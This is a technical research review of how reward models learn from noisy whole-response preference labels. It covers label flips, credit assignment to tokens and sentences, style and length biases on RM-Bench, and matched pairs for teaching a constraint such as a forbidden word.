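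The corrupted models' own scores still rose as the number of candidates grew. Wu calls this an illusion of optimisation, but any scorer would produce it, because the highest of 64 random numbers is usually higher than the highest of 8. The more serious limitation is that the grader learned from the original HH-RLHF labels, so its grades probably don't reflect any type of violation the annotators overlooked.

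### Flipping selected pairs

The language-model judges in Wu's choice-blindness experiment accepted a false account of their choice more often when their preference was weak. To test the effect of errors on such pairs, Wu trained reward models after flipping either the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward margins or the 30% with the largest. Flipping the smallest-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal for both architectures. DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model, almost as many as with 50% random flips. Flipping the largest-margin pairs left the signal mostly intact, and DeBERTa ranked 23% of pairs differently.

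This result is hard to reconcile with how the loss works. Suppose a reward model has one feature to learn from ten correctly labelled pairs. Three pairs differ in the feature by 3, four by 1 and three by 0.2. At the start of training, each pair moves the feature's weight in proportion to its difference, and the differences add up to 13.6. Flipping the labels of the three pairs that differ least only reduces the total to 12.4. Flipping the three that differ most makes it −4.4, so the model learns the feature backwards.

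A real network learns many features at once, and a small margin can hide two large differences that offset each other. Even so, the labels on pairs with small margins should be the closest to random, so flipping them should change little. Wu doesn't say which model's margins ranked the pairs, and the outcome would be much easier to explain if the two conditions were swapped. Until someone replicates the result, it is weak evidence that errors on close pairs do the most damage.

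Both conditions also flip every label in the selected group. Menon and colleagues guarantee that the winner of each pair is preserved if the pair's flip rate is below one half, so their guarantee does not cover these conditions. The noisy run by Aouad and colleagues stays within that limit. They drew each label from a Bradley–Terry model of the true rewards, so a pair with a reward difference of 0.5 got the wrong label 38% of the time and a pair with a difference of 3 only 5% of the time. Overall, 33.6% of labels were wrong, mostly on close pairs.

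True reward still grew with the number of comparisons roughly as the scaling law predicts. For the reward models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, the square-root-logarithmic curve explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variance, compared with about 99% without noise. Aouad and colleagues suspect that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons. The fit describes only the shape of the curve, so true reward could follow the same shape while growing much less.

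In two experiments, the flips depend on content, which makes them more like the errors of annotators who overlook a violation. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random flips with flips chosen by response length, which create a bias towards shorter responses. It used versions of Pythia-2.8B trained on Anthropic's HH data. At length-dependent flip rates of 20% or more, Dr.DPO, which explicitly models label noise, did worse than plain DPO. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a correction for uniform flips widened the mistaken preference for B. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses flips that depend on features of the pair and reports that accuracy fell sharply for every existing method it tested.

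Neither experiment trained a separate reward model. With DPO-type methods, researchers infer a reward from how much more probable a response is under the tuned language model than under the starting model. A separate reward model is trained with a similar loss and may well react similarly to corrupted labels, but these results don't establish that.

### Which kinds of pairs lose most?

An average score can hide larger drops on particular kinds of pairs. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report separate scores for the four categories of RewardBench in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2, using labels with seven levels from −3 ("significantly worse") to +3 ("significantly better"). Their loss function, unlike Bradley–Terry, learns cut-off points that divide the possible reward differences into seven ranges, and it penalises the model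 for giving a low probability to the range that matches the label.

Labels were corrupted by replacing them with a level drawn at random, which is milder than flipping them. Of the seven levels, three favour the right response, three favour the wrong one and one is a tie. Replacing half of the labels that favour one response therefore reverses only about 21% of those labels and turns another 7% into ties. Random labels favour neither response on average, so replacing half of the labels halves the average signal, as flipping 25% of them would.

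| Labels replaced | Flip rate with the same average signal | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 94.1% | 72.8% | 89.7% | 80.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 93.0% | 67.8% | 88.5% | 72.2% |
| 50% | 25% | 89.4% | 63.6% | 87.8% | 61.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 87.2% | 54.8% | 74.3% | 72.4% |
| 100% | 50% | 54.2% | 44.1% | 48.0% | 66.8% |

When half of the labels were replaced, scores fell by 1.9 points on Safety, 9.2 on Chat Hard and 18.5 on Reasoning. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that preferences about safety have a clearer signal, while difficult chat and reasoning tasks depend more on clean labels. That explanation would fit the small training updates that Xie and colleagues found for reasoning pairs.

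The Reasoning scores are too erratic to support this by themselves. The model did better with 75% of labels replaced than with 50%, and it scored 66.8% even when every label was random. The decline in Chat Hard is more convincing because the score fell each time more labels were replaced. But Chat Hard covers many kinds of difficulty, so it doesn't isolate constraint violations.

In a second condition, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels one level up or down with equal probability. Even when they moved every label, the average RewardBench score stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% without noise. They call this noise systematic, but it has little in common with overlooked violations, because a one-level move can turn a slight preference into a tie but can never reverse a preference.

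Noise can also seem harmless when a score is already close to chance, because the score has little room to fall. On RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models, the same models scored 51.5% on code with clean labels and 50.0% with half of the labels replaced, and their score on mathematics barely changed from 55.8%. Dedicated reward models get only about 57% of pairs right when the worse response breaks a single constraint, so added noise could eliminate that ability while lowering the score by just seven points.

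### What this implies for a forbidden word

A literature search found no experiment that varies label noise and measures accuracy on constraints separately, though one may exist. Recent studies of noisy labels usually report an overall result. For example, *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) compares win rates at flip rates of 0, 20 and 40%, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* measures how far predicted scores are from the true ratings. The effect of noise on how well reward models detect violations therefore has to be inferred.

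Overall accuracy would almost certainly not show that noise had made the model worse at detecting small violations. Suppose 1% of test pairs depend on a small violation, and noise lowers accuracy on those pairs from 57% to 50%. Average accuracy then falls by 0.07 points. Wu's test set is large, but its standard error is still about half a point, so this change would be too small to distinguish from sampling error. Even if the model went from ranking all of these pairs correctly to ranking all of them wrongly, average accuracy would fall by only one point.

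Random flips are also a greater problem for rare differences than for common ones. At a flip rate of 30%, the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF are about as informative as 26,000 clean ones, which is still enough to learn what annotators generally like. If a constraint decides only one pair in 1,000, its 161 relevant pairs are about as informative as 26 clean ones. By the earlier calculation, the model needs about 200 when the responses are equally well written and one annotator in five notices the violation. A reward model could therefore keep most of its average accuracy but have too little data to learn the constraint, unless it can transfer a general penalty for broken instructions from other constraints.

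Small-margin pairs are an imperfect substitute for pairs with subtle violations. Small margins change sign more easily when estimates are noisy, so noise is more likely to erase the penalty for a violation if that penalty is small. But a margin may also be small because two responses are equally good or because annotators have different tastes. B and A have a small margin because B's better writing offsets its use of "however". And a reward model that has learned to recognise broken instructions could put a wide margin between B and its edited copy, although they differ by only one word.

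Random flips may even reduce the harm from overlooked violations. In the earlier example, annotators who missed the "however" gave B 56% of the labels. Randomly flipping 30% of the labels reduces B's share to 52.4%, because the flips weaken mistaken preferences as well as correct ones. A reward model can therefore be very robust to random flips and still prefer B at every flip rate, including zero.

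Researchers could measure the effect directly by starting with response pairs whose compliance a program can check and labeling them all correctly. They would then flip labels at random in one copy of the dataset, and in another copy flip the same number only where the violating response is better written. They would train a separate reward model on each copy and have it rank matched pairs that differ in a single violation. About 400 such pairs would be enough to distinguish an accuracy of 57% from chance.

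## Can one label for a whole response teach a model which part is wrong?

Even if there were no label noise, so that annotators saw every violation and each label recorded what they truly preferred, a reward model would still have a problem because each label applies to a whole response. The model can rank A above B without locating the forbidden "however". But it has to penalize the word itself, not something that usually appears beside it, or the ranking will fail when one appears without the other.

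Suppose that every training response with a forbidden "however" also contains a rambling sentence, and that no other response contains either. If 88% of annotators prefer a clean response to one with both faults, the Bradley–Terry model puts the joint penalty at 2 points, but the labels don't determine how to divide those points between the two faults.

| Penalty for the word | Penalty for rambling | Response with both | Response with only the word |
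|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

All three rows fit the training labels equally well, however many pairs the dataset contains. They differ on B, which uses the word but doesn't ramble.

Training assigns more of the penalty to whichever fault the network represents more strongly. In a linear reward model whose weights start at zero, each fault's share is proportional to the square of its feature's size. If the rambling feature is three times as large as the feature for the forbidden word, a 2-point penalty splits into 1.8 points for rambling and 0.2 for the word. A language model trained on this reward could then recover 90% of the lost points by cutting the rambling while keeping the forbidden "however".

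Pairs in which the faults occur separately show how large each penalty is. If a response with only the word loses half a point against a clean one, the penalties must be 0.5 and 1.5. The faults can sometimes occur together, but the more they do, the more data the estimate needs. In ordinary linear regression, two features with a correlation of $\rho$ require $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as much data as uncorrelated ones, which is about 5 times as much at a correlation of 0.9 and 50 times at 0.99. The Bradley–Terry model behaves in roughly the same way.

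### Inferring which part is responsible

This kind of problem is called multiple-instance learning. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) describes the data as "bags" of "instances". Each bag has a label, and the model has to work out the labels of the instances. Here a response is a bag and its sentences are the instances. If the rule forbids a word, a response breaks the rule when at least one of its sentences contains that word.

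Avrim Blum and Adam Kalai showed in 1998 that this problem reduces to learning with random label noise, provided that the instances in a bag are independent draws from the same distribution. The argument is short enough to check. Take one sentence at random from each response and give it the response's label. A sentence that contains the forbidden word always gets the label "violating", which is correct. A clean sentence gets the wrong label only if one of the other sentences breaks the rule. If a response has $k$ sentences and each has a probability $p$ of breaking the rule, this happens with probability

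$$1-(1-p)^{k-1}$$

In a 20-sentence response, a clean sentence gets the label "violating" 17% of the time when $p$ is 0.01 and 62% of the time when $p$ is 0.05. Even at 62%, a model can tell clean sentences from offending ones, because offending ones get that label every time.

Under the independence assumption, the error rate is the same for every clean sentence, whatever it says. Real responses break this assumption. In the earlier example, the rambling sentence always appears with the forbidden word, so it is also labeled "violating" every time, and the model again can't tell which of the two is the violation.

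Preference pairs work similarly, and this report's own rough calculation suggests how many a model might need. Suppose that in each relevant pair, exactly one response contains the forbidden word "however", and that response always loses. Suppose also that 10,000 harmless words each appear in only one response of each pair, with a 50% chance of being in the losing one. After 7 pairs, about 78 of the harmless words will also have been in the losing response every time. The expected number falls below one after 14 pairs and is about 0.01 after 20. If the number of harmless words doubles, only one more pair is needed.

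A model can therefore learn quickly from coarse labels which word is responsible, provided the labels are correct and the other differences vary independently. The earlier estimate of about 200 relevant pairs was larger because only one annotator in five noticed the violation. In real data, annotators also choose between many pairs based on style, which tends to vary together with the wording, so 20 pairs is far too optimistic.

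### Recovering step rewards from a total

Early and colleagues tested how well a model can infer the rewards of individual steps when given only their total. In four of their five tasks, a simulated agent moves in a two-dimensional space for 100 steps, and a program calculates its total score. In the "Key" task, entering a treasure zone earns a reward only if the agent has already picked up a key. The value of a step therefore depends on earlier steps, just as a fourth bullet point breaks a limit of three only because of the bullets before it.

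The researchers compared four neural networks. The first predicts the total reward from its internal state at the end of the episode, and the researchers then calculated its step rewards as the differences between successive partial predictions. The other three predict a reward at every step and add them up. An ordinary reward model resembles the first network, since it gives one number after reading the complete response. The table shows the mean squared errors on the Key task, averaged over ten runs.

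| Network | Error on totals | Error on step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, adds step rewards | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Memory, one final prediction | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Memory, adds step rewards | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| Memory and direct access to the current step, adds step rewards | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The network that predicted total rewards best had about ten times the step error of the network that predicted step rewards best. Its average step error has a standard error of 0.008, so a few bad runs might account for much of the difference, but Early and colleagues report that it also struggled with step rewards on the other tasks. High accuracy on whole responses is therefore weak evidence that a reward model penalizes the right parts.

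Errors in the step rewards affected what agents learned. In a modified Lunar Lander game, the craft had to stay on a landing pad for 50 steps, then take off again and hover. Agents trained on rewards from any of the three networks with memory learned to use the pad, but only those trained on rewards from the last network in the table reliably learned to hover.

To test the effect of noise, the researchers swapped the totals of randomly chosen episodes. On all but one measure, they had to swap at least 30% before the best network did as badly as the one without memory had done on clean labels. This is a weak standard, because the network without memory can't represent these tasks at all. The labels were also exact totals, which convey far more than a preference between two episodes. The results show that a model can recover the value of individual steps from coarse labels, but not that preference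 labels would be enough.

### Adding, averaging or taking the worst part

A model that scores parts needs a rule for combining the scores into one for the whole response. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, trained models to give every token (a word or piece of a word) a score between 0 and 1, so that the combined scores matched preferences between whole texts. For a text with $T$ token scores $r_t$, they compared four rules:

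$$\text{sum} = \sum_t r_t \qquad\qquad \text{average} = \frac{C}{T}\sum_t r_t$$

$$\text{soft maximum} = C\beta \log \sum_t e^{r_t/\beta} \qquad\qquad \text{soft minimum} = -C\beta \log \sum_t e^{-r_t/\beta}$$

$C$ is the average length of the texts under comparison, and it keeps the other rules on roughly the same scale as the sum. The temperature $\beta$ sets how closely the soft versions follow the single highest or lowest score. (It is unrelated to the $\beta$ in reinforcement learning.)

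The same rules work for sentences. Suppose a response has 20 sentences, each scoring 1, and a forbidden word lowers one sentence's score to 0. If we leave out the factor $C$, the response's score falls as follows.

| Rule | Fall in the response's score |
|---|---|
| Sum | 1 |
| Average | 0.05 |
| Minimum | 1 |
| Soft minimum, β = 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Soft minimum, β = 2 | 0.064 |
| Soft maximum, β = 2 | 0.040 |
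| Maximum | 0 |

Averaging over 20 sentences reduces a violation's weight to a twentieth, while the sum and the minimum keep its full weight. But under the sum, good sentences elsewhere can still outweigh the violation. Suppose response A has 20 sentences that each score 0.8, and response B has 19 that each score 0.9 and one violation that scores 0. B scores higher on both the sum (17.1 to 16) and the average (0.855 to 0.8). These two rules always give the same ranking when responses have the same number of sentences. Under the minimum, A scores higher, by 0.8 to 0, however good B's other sentences are.

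Yang and colleagues point out that the sum also favours long responses when all the scores are positive. If B had five more sentences that each scored 0.9, it would gain 4.5 points even if none of its errors were fixed. Averaging the scores removes this advantage.

Yang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2. At that temperature, as the table shows, a soft minimum treats one bad sentence almost as an average does, because the scores differ by at most 1. Their formula also sums the exponentials without dividing by their number, so length affects the result, although they say the soft minimum is not confounded by length. With identical scores, doubling the number of parts lowers the result by $2\log 2 = 1.39$ before multiplication by $C$, far more than the forbidden word lowers it. Averaging the exponentials instead would remove this effect.

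A hard minimum ignores a second violation that is no worse than the first, and one false alarm gives a good response a low score. Training also updates only the score of the lowest-scoring sentence in each response. If the model initially scores a harmless sentence lowest in the losing response, the update lowers that score further. The error persists until similar sentences score lowest in enough winning responses.

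In tests on two sets of news summaries, the average did best and the soft maximum worst. On the XSum dataset, scores for word overlap with a reference summary were 33.62 for the average, 33.57 for the soft minimum, 33.27 for the sum and 32.50 for the soft maximum. The preferences came from an automatic metric, and the prompts contained no rule that a single word could break. The results support averaging for general summary quality, where a small fault should count for little. In principle, the minimum is better suited to a strict ban.

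### When are totals enough?

Learning from whole responses might seem to require far more data than learning from labelled steps, since the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions it doesn't. In their setting, a policy (a rule for choosing the next step) produces a sequence of $H$ steps, each with its own reward, and the data show only the total. The learner chooses the step-reward function whose totals best fit the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error in estimating the average total reward of any policy $\pi$ is at most of order

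$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of labelled sequences and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one. Because of the logarithm, doubling the number of candidates only slightly increases the number of labelled sequences needed, as with the harmless words above.

The coverage coefficient $C_{\text{sa}}$ compares how often the policy $\pi$ and the policy that produced the training data reach a given state and take a given step there. It is the largest ratio of the first frequency to the second across all states and steps. If $\pi$ takes a certain step 10% of the time and the training responses contain it 1% of the time, the coefficient is at least 10. If the training responses never contain that step, the coefficient is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

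Earlier analyses often relied on coverage of whole sequences, which can be exponentially worse. Suppose a new policy is twice as likely as the policy that produced the data to take a particular option at each of 20 independent steps. The ratio is 2 for each step but $2^{20}$, or about a million, for the whole sequence. The theorem needs only the ratio of 2. The number of sequences needed grows polynomially with length but can still be large, since keeping the bound constant takes $H^3$ times as many sequences, or 8,000 times as many for 20 steps.

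The main difficulty in the proof is that errors can cancel. A learner might overrate the first half of every response by one point, underrate the second half by one point, and still predict every total correctly. Jia and colleagues address this using the fact that different sequences pass through the same state, so the same ending follows different openings. Suppose two openings are worth 3 and 1, and two endings are worth 2 and 4. The four combinations total 5, 7, 3 and 5, which shows that the first opening is 2 points better than the second, and the second ending is 2 points better than the first. The same kind of evidence separates the forbidden word from the rambling sentence.

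But openings worth 4 and 2 and endings worth 1 and 3 would produce the same four totals. The theorem therefore guarantees accurate average totals but not accurate scores for individual steps, so a learner can satisfy it without identifying where a response went wrong.

For preference labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, Jia and colleagues prove a similar bound with an additional factor of $V e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the largest possible total reward. The term $e^{2V}$ is about 7 when $V$ is 1 and about 3,000 when $V$ is 4. They regard this exponential growth as a basic feature of the Bradley–Terry model. When one response is much better than another, it wins nearly every comparison, so the labels give little information about how much better it is.

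If annotators never disagree, their labels give only the order of the responses. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that if such preferences depend on summed rewards, even an unlimited number of them may not identify a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. Suppose annotators always prefer a clean response to one with a forbidden word, and always prefer a response with the forbidden word to one that rambles. Those labels alone don't determine whether using the forbidden word twice is better or worse than including one rambling sentence.

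The coverage result is of limited help for language models. In the usual set-up, each token is a step and the state is all the text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps essentially becomes coverage of whole sequences, and the exponential advantage disappears. The advantage remains in problems such as robotics, where different paths can lead to the same position. Scoring each sentence without its context would increase the overlap between responses, but the model couldn't detect a fourth bullet or any other violation that depends on earlier text.

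### Right answers and wrong steps

Researchers can test learning from outcomes on math problems, because a program can check the final answer and people can check each step. Jia and colleagues assume that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, which isn't quite true of a mathematical solution. A wrong step can still lead to the right answer, for example when two errors cancel, and training on the answer's label then rewards the wrong step.

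Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared supervising final answers alone with supervising each step on school-level math problems. Supervising final answers led to about as many correct answers, but getting the reasoning right as well required step labels or a reward model that imitated them. A reward model trained on final-answer labels still learned to judge steps to some extent. Its scores for steps agreed with human labels for those steps more often than with the final-answer labels it was trained on.

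This is encouraging evidence that a model can learn about parts of a response from labels on the whole, but mathematics is a favourable case. A wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, so the outcome label reflects it. A forbidden "however" in a summary leaves the rest intact, and it affects the label only if an annotator cares enough to reject the response over it.

When a checker is available, researchers can convert outcomes into step labels by having a language model finish the same partial response many times and measuring how often it succeeds. Suppose "however" is forbidden, and 70% of completions that start just before the word appears avoid it. Once it has appeared, none can comply. A step's advantage is the success rate after it minus the success rate before it, which is −0.7 for the forbidden word and 0 for every later token. Jia and colleagues prove that using the advantages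 of any policy as step rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. Using the success rates themselves can lead to a worse policy. In this example, every token after the violation would also score 0, so an early "however" would reduce the total reward more than a late one.

This method can locate the word precisely, but the information comes from checking whether complete responses violate the constraint. If a reward model scored the completions instead, and "however" didn't affect its scores, the estimated advantage would be zero.

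### Token scores from a preference-trained language model

Although DPO involves no separate reward model, researchers can calculate a reward for each token from the tuned language model:

$$\hat r_t = \beta\,\big(\log p_t^{\text{after}} - \log p_t^{\text{before}}\big)$$

The two probabilities are the language model's probabilities for token $t$ after and before tuning, given the prompt and the response so far. If tuning lowers the probability of "however" at one position from 2% to 0.5% and $\beta$ is 0.1, the word gets a reward of −0.14. These rewards add up to the score that DPO uses to compare responses, so they seem to show which tokens the model learned to treat as good or bad.

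Labels on whole responses only constrain the total score. Suppose one scoring function gives −1 to each forbidden word, while another gives −1 to the full stop at the end of any sentence containing one. The second function is possible because a token's score can depend on everything before it. If no sentence contains the word twice, both functions give every complete response the same total. Better pairs could help tell a penalty for the forbidden word from a penalty for rambling, but no number or choice of pairs can distinguish these two functions.

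Knox and colleagues' results lead to a similar conclusion. They propose that people judge a sequence of choices by its regret, meaning how far each choice fell short of the best one available, rather than by the sum of its rewards. They argue that this better explains human preferences in a simulated grid world. But the two models predict the same preferences when both sequences start from the same state and run to their end, and each choice fully determines the next state. Two complete responses to one prompt meet all these conditions, so preferences between them can't show whether a token's score should represent an immediate reward or a mistake in choosing the token.

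Several methods try to make token rewards more useful, but their evaluations mostly measure the quality of whole responses. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces DPO-BMC, which trains on edited pairs and gives more weight to the tokens that differ between the two responses. On held-out pairs, the whole-response reward calculated from the tuned model favoured the preferred response 73.6% of the time, against 72.2% for plain DPO, and the average margin rose from 0.54 to 0.74.

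Jiang and colleagues show token rewards for only one example, in which the prompt asks for five numbers in descending order. Plain DPO gave nearly uniform rewards, though it gave lower ones to some wrong tokens, such as "13". DPO-BMC gave higher rewards to "descending order" and penalised the wrong tokens more clearly. One example can't show how often either method finds the error.

*T-REG* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives token rewards by prompting a language model to rewrite a response, first to make it better and then to make it worse. A token that is more probable under the first prompt gets a positive reward. The reward depends on the ratio of the two probabilities and lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so a token with a probability of 30% under the first prompt and 10% under the second gets 0.25. During preference training, an extra term in the loss pushes DPO's token rewards towards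 these values.

One of the three examples in the T-REG paper is a fine-grained violation. The prompt asks for the word "Test" with only its first letter capitalised, and the response puts the whole word in capitals. Plain DPO gave this error a positive reward, and T-REG gave it a negative one. T-REG's additional information came from the rewriting prompts, so this doesn't show that the preference labels taught the model to locate the error. If anything, the example shows that training on whole-response labels alone failed to identify the error here.

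T-REG also improved general performance. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with T-REG had a length-adjusted win rate of 50.8% on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses, against 47.0% with plain DPO. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the rewards from the rewriting prompts with DPO's own token rewards, the win rate fell to 49.8%. On Arena-Hard, a harder set of prompts, the same replacement lowered the win rate from 40.3% to 36.9%, close to plain DPO's 35.9%. A higher win rate doesn't establish that the token rewards are accurate, since changing the weights of tokens can improve training for other reasons.

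Token rewards also change considerably during training. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, found that only 56% of the tokens with the largest rewards early in training were still among the largest at the end. Their method recalculates each token's weight during training, using the size of its reward and how uncertain the original model was at that token. Only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth by weight early in training were still there late in training, compared with 20% by chance.

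Zhao and colleagues report that other researchers found DPO's token rewards can give too much importance to punctuation and line breaks. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to measuring the rewards too early in training, and show that the importance rankings get closer to the final ranking as training continues. But a ranking can stabilize without being correct, and the correlation reaches 1.0 at the last checkpoint only because that checkpoint is compared with itself. They also acknowledge that the token rewards are not unique, for the same reason that a penalty can move from the forbidden word to the full stop.

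Se-DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 50.6%, compared with 40.8% for plain DPO trained on the same pairs. Its score on MT-Bench, another general test, fell from 8.2 to 6.9. Neither result shows whether the tokens with the most weight were the ones that made a response better or worse.

Tokens may be too small a unit for assigning rewards. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that one score for a response is not enough to determine token rewards, and that dividing a noisy score too finely can make training less stable. They start with sentences instead, replacing each one with alternatives and measuring how the reward model's score changes. This is like scoring B with and without its "however", and it can reveal a penalty the reward model has already learned.

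Chen and colleagues' next step hides some of that information. They divide the total score among sentences in proportion to weights that are always positive, so if a response scores +2 overall, every sentence gets a positive share, including the one with the forbidden word. This may make reinforcement learning more stable, which is their aim, but it can't mark one sentence as bad in an otherwise good response.

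Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no benchmark for token-level rewards. A simple test could use forbidden words, because a program can locate them exactly. Researchers would take 100 responses of 20 sentences, each response with one forbidden word, and count how often the sentence with the lowest reward contains it. They would score sentences instead of tokens because the penalty may fall on the full stop rather than the word. Guessing would find about 5 of the 100 violations, so finding 12 or more would be clear evidence that the model locates them better than chance. Prompts that allow the word would serve as a control.

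## Which preference pairs teach the constraint and not the style?

A reward model can match many preference labels without using the prompt. In open preference datasets, annotators chose the longer response 56–63% of the time, according to figures cited in *Patterning in Practice*, so always picking the longer response would match that share of the labels.

A shortcut such as length strongly influences training because it applies to almost every pair. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, annotators prefer the longer response in 60% of them, and 10 pairs differ in a violation that annotators reject 90% of the time. Learning the length preference lowers the loss by 0.020 per pair, or about 20 in total. Learning the constraint lowers it by 0.368 per pair, but only on 10 pairs, or about 3.7 in total. A large network can learn both, but it will usually learn length first, which can then weaken the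 training signal for the constraint. If the compliant response in a pair is also the longer one, and length already puts its score 2 points ahead, the pair's weight in training falls from 0.5 to 0.119.

Cleaner labels don't solve this problem, because the labels can all be correct and still fit a preference for length as well as a preference for compliance. The data has to include pairs that distinguish the two preferences.

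### How much does style count?

*RM-Bench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that measures how far style distorts a reward model's rankings. Its prompts cover chat, code, mathematics and safety, and each comes with a correct and an incorrect response. Each response is written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every version of the correct response with every version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt, grouped into three levels of difficulty.

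| | Incorrect: short | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Correct: detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Correct: detailed, Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In a hard pair, the worse response has the richer style, as response B does. Even the best of the nearly 40 reward models in the original tests struggled to beat chance on these pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that some newer models do much better.

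| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style relative to correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% | 1.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% | 0.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 0.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 0.4 |
| Skywork-V2-8B (Llama) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 0.2 |
| Skywork-V2-8B, extra data | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 0.1 |

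The last column is a rough estimate of how much style affects a model's scores relative to correctness. It assumes that the gaps between a model's scores follow a normal distribution, that correctness shifts the average gap by $c$ standard deviations, and that style shifts it by $s$. The three accuracies are then $\Phi(c+s)$, $\Phi(c)$ and $\Phi(c-s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the column gives $s/c$. Style counted for more than correctness in the oldest model in the table, and counts for about a quarter as much as correctness in Skywork-V2-8B.

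A reward model can score well on RM-Bench and still be biased. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, three of them from the Skywork-V2 series, on school mathematics problems. It compared an incorrect answer of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words, and then with a padded version of the correct answer, about 477 words. An unbiased model would prefer both correct versions to the incorrect one equally often. An older model built on DeBERTa favoured padded answers, but several newer ones penalised them, so that a short wrong answer could beat a long right one. Fein and colleagues link the penalty to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. Accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer began with an expression of doubt.

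In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a second test from public chatbot votes, using pairs in which style conflicts with the voters' choice. The 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model ranked only 22.9% of these pairs correctly, compared with about 60% of RM-Bench's hard pairs. Any model that uses style will score poorly on pairs selected this way, but a score this far below chance means that style still decides many of this model's rankings.

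### Does the reward depend on the prompt?

The word "however" breaks a rule only if the prompt forbids it. A reward model therefore hasn't learned the constraint unless its score for the same text changes with the prompt.

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that, on reasoning tasks, deleting the question generally caused a smaller absolute change in the reward than deleting other parts of the input. A worked solution usually repeats the question's numbers and much of its wording, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. However, a summary that uses a forbidden word doesn't show that the word was forbidden, so a reward model needs the prompt to detect the violation.

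*Poolwise* (2026) replaced the real prompt with a generic one. For three reward models, the network's internal state after reading the response under the generic prompt predicted 38%, 40% and 65% of the variation in average reward between prompts. Much of the variation that seemed to depend on the prompt could therefore be predicted without it. The prompt still mattered, however, because on the HelpSteer dataset the correlation between a prompt's average reward and its human ratings fell to between −0.03 and 0.15 under the generic prompt. Both results are only indirect evidence about constraints, since they compare average rewards between prompts, while a constraint has to change the ranking of responses to the same prompt.

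*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) treats the embedding of a response as the sum of a part that reflects the prompt's intention and a part unrelated to the prompt, and its training method encourages the reward model to use the first. This should help the model avoid rewarding polished answers that are off topic. It probably helps less when the prompt bans a single word, because the ban may hardly change the prompt's embedding.

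### What a matched pair isolates

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a formal definition of a reward that ignores style. Let $T(z)$ be the prompt and response as they would be if a feature such as length had the value $z$. The reward is counterfactually invariant to that feature if

$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

For a constraint, by contrast, the presence of a feature such as "however" should change the reward, but only if the prompt forbids the word.

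A matched pair, such as B and its edited copy, provides the evidence for such a change, because style can't explain the label. But the pair is still consistent with two rules: "penalise 'however' when the prompt forbids it" and "penalise 'however' always". To rule out the second, the dataset needs the same two responses under a prompt that requires the word, with the label reversed. A reward model that ignores the prompt gives both pairs the same score difference $d$, and its average loss is

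$$\tfrac12\big[-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)\big] \ \ge\ 0.693$$

The minimum is at $d = 0$, where the model does no better than guessing. The model can lower the loss further only by using the prompt.

Matched pairs also affect the size of the penalty. With a noticing rate of 0.2, annotators choose the edited copy over B 60% of the time, a margin of only 0.41. If a program labels the pair with 95% accuracy, the margin is 2.94. Better writing was worth about 0.85 points in the earlier example, so a penalty of 2.94 would put A about 2.1 points above B. This penalty reflects how reliable the labels are, not how much the user minds the word, so a trivial fault that a program always detects would get an even larger one.

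The drawback of matched pairs, which Xie and colleagues identified, is that nearly identical responses produce weak training updates. But developers can easily generate many matched pairs. Suppose a dataset of 200,000 pairs contains 20 in which the forbidden word makes the difference. Adding 2,000 matched pairs raises the share of such pairs from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

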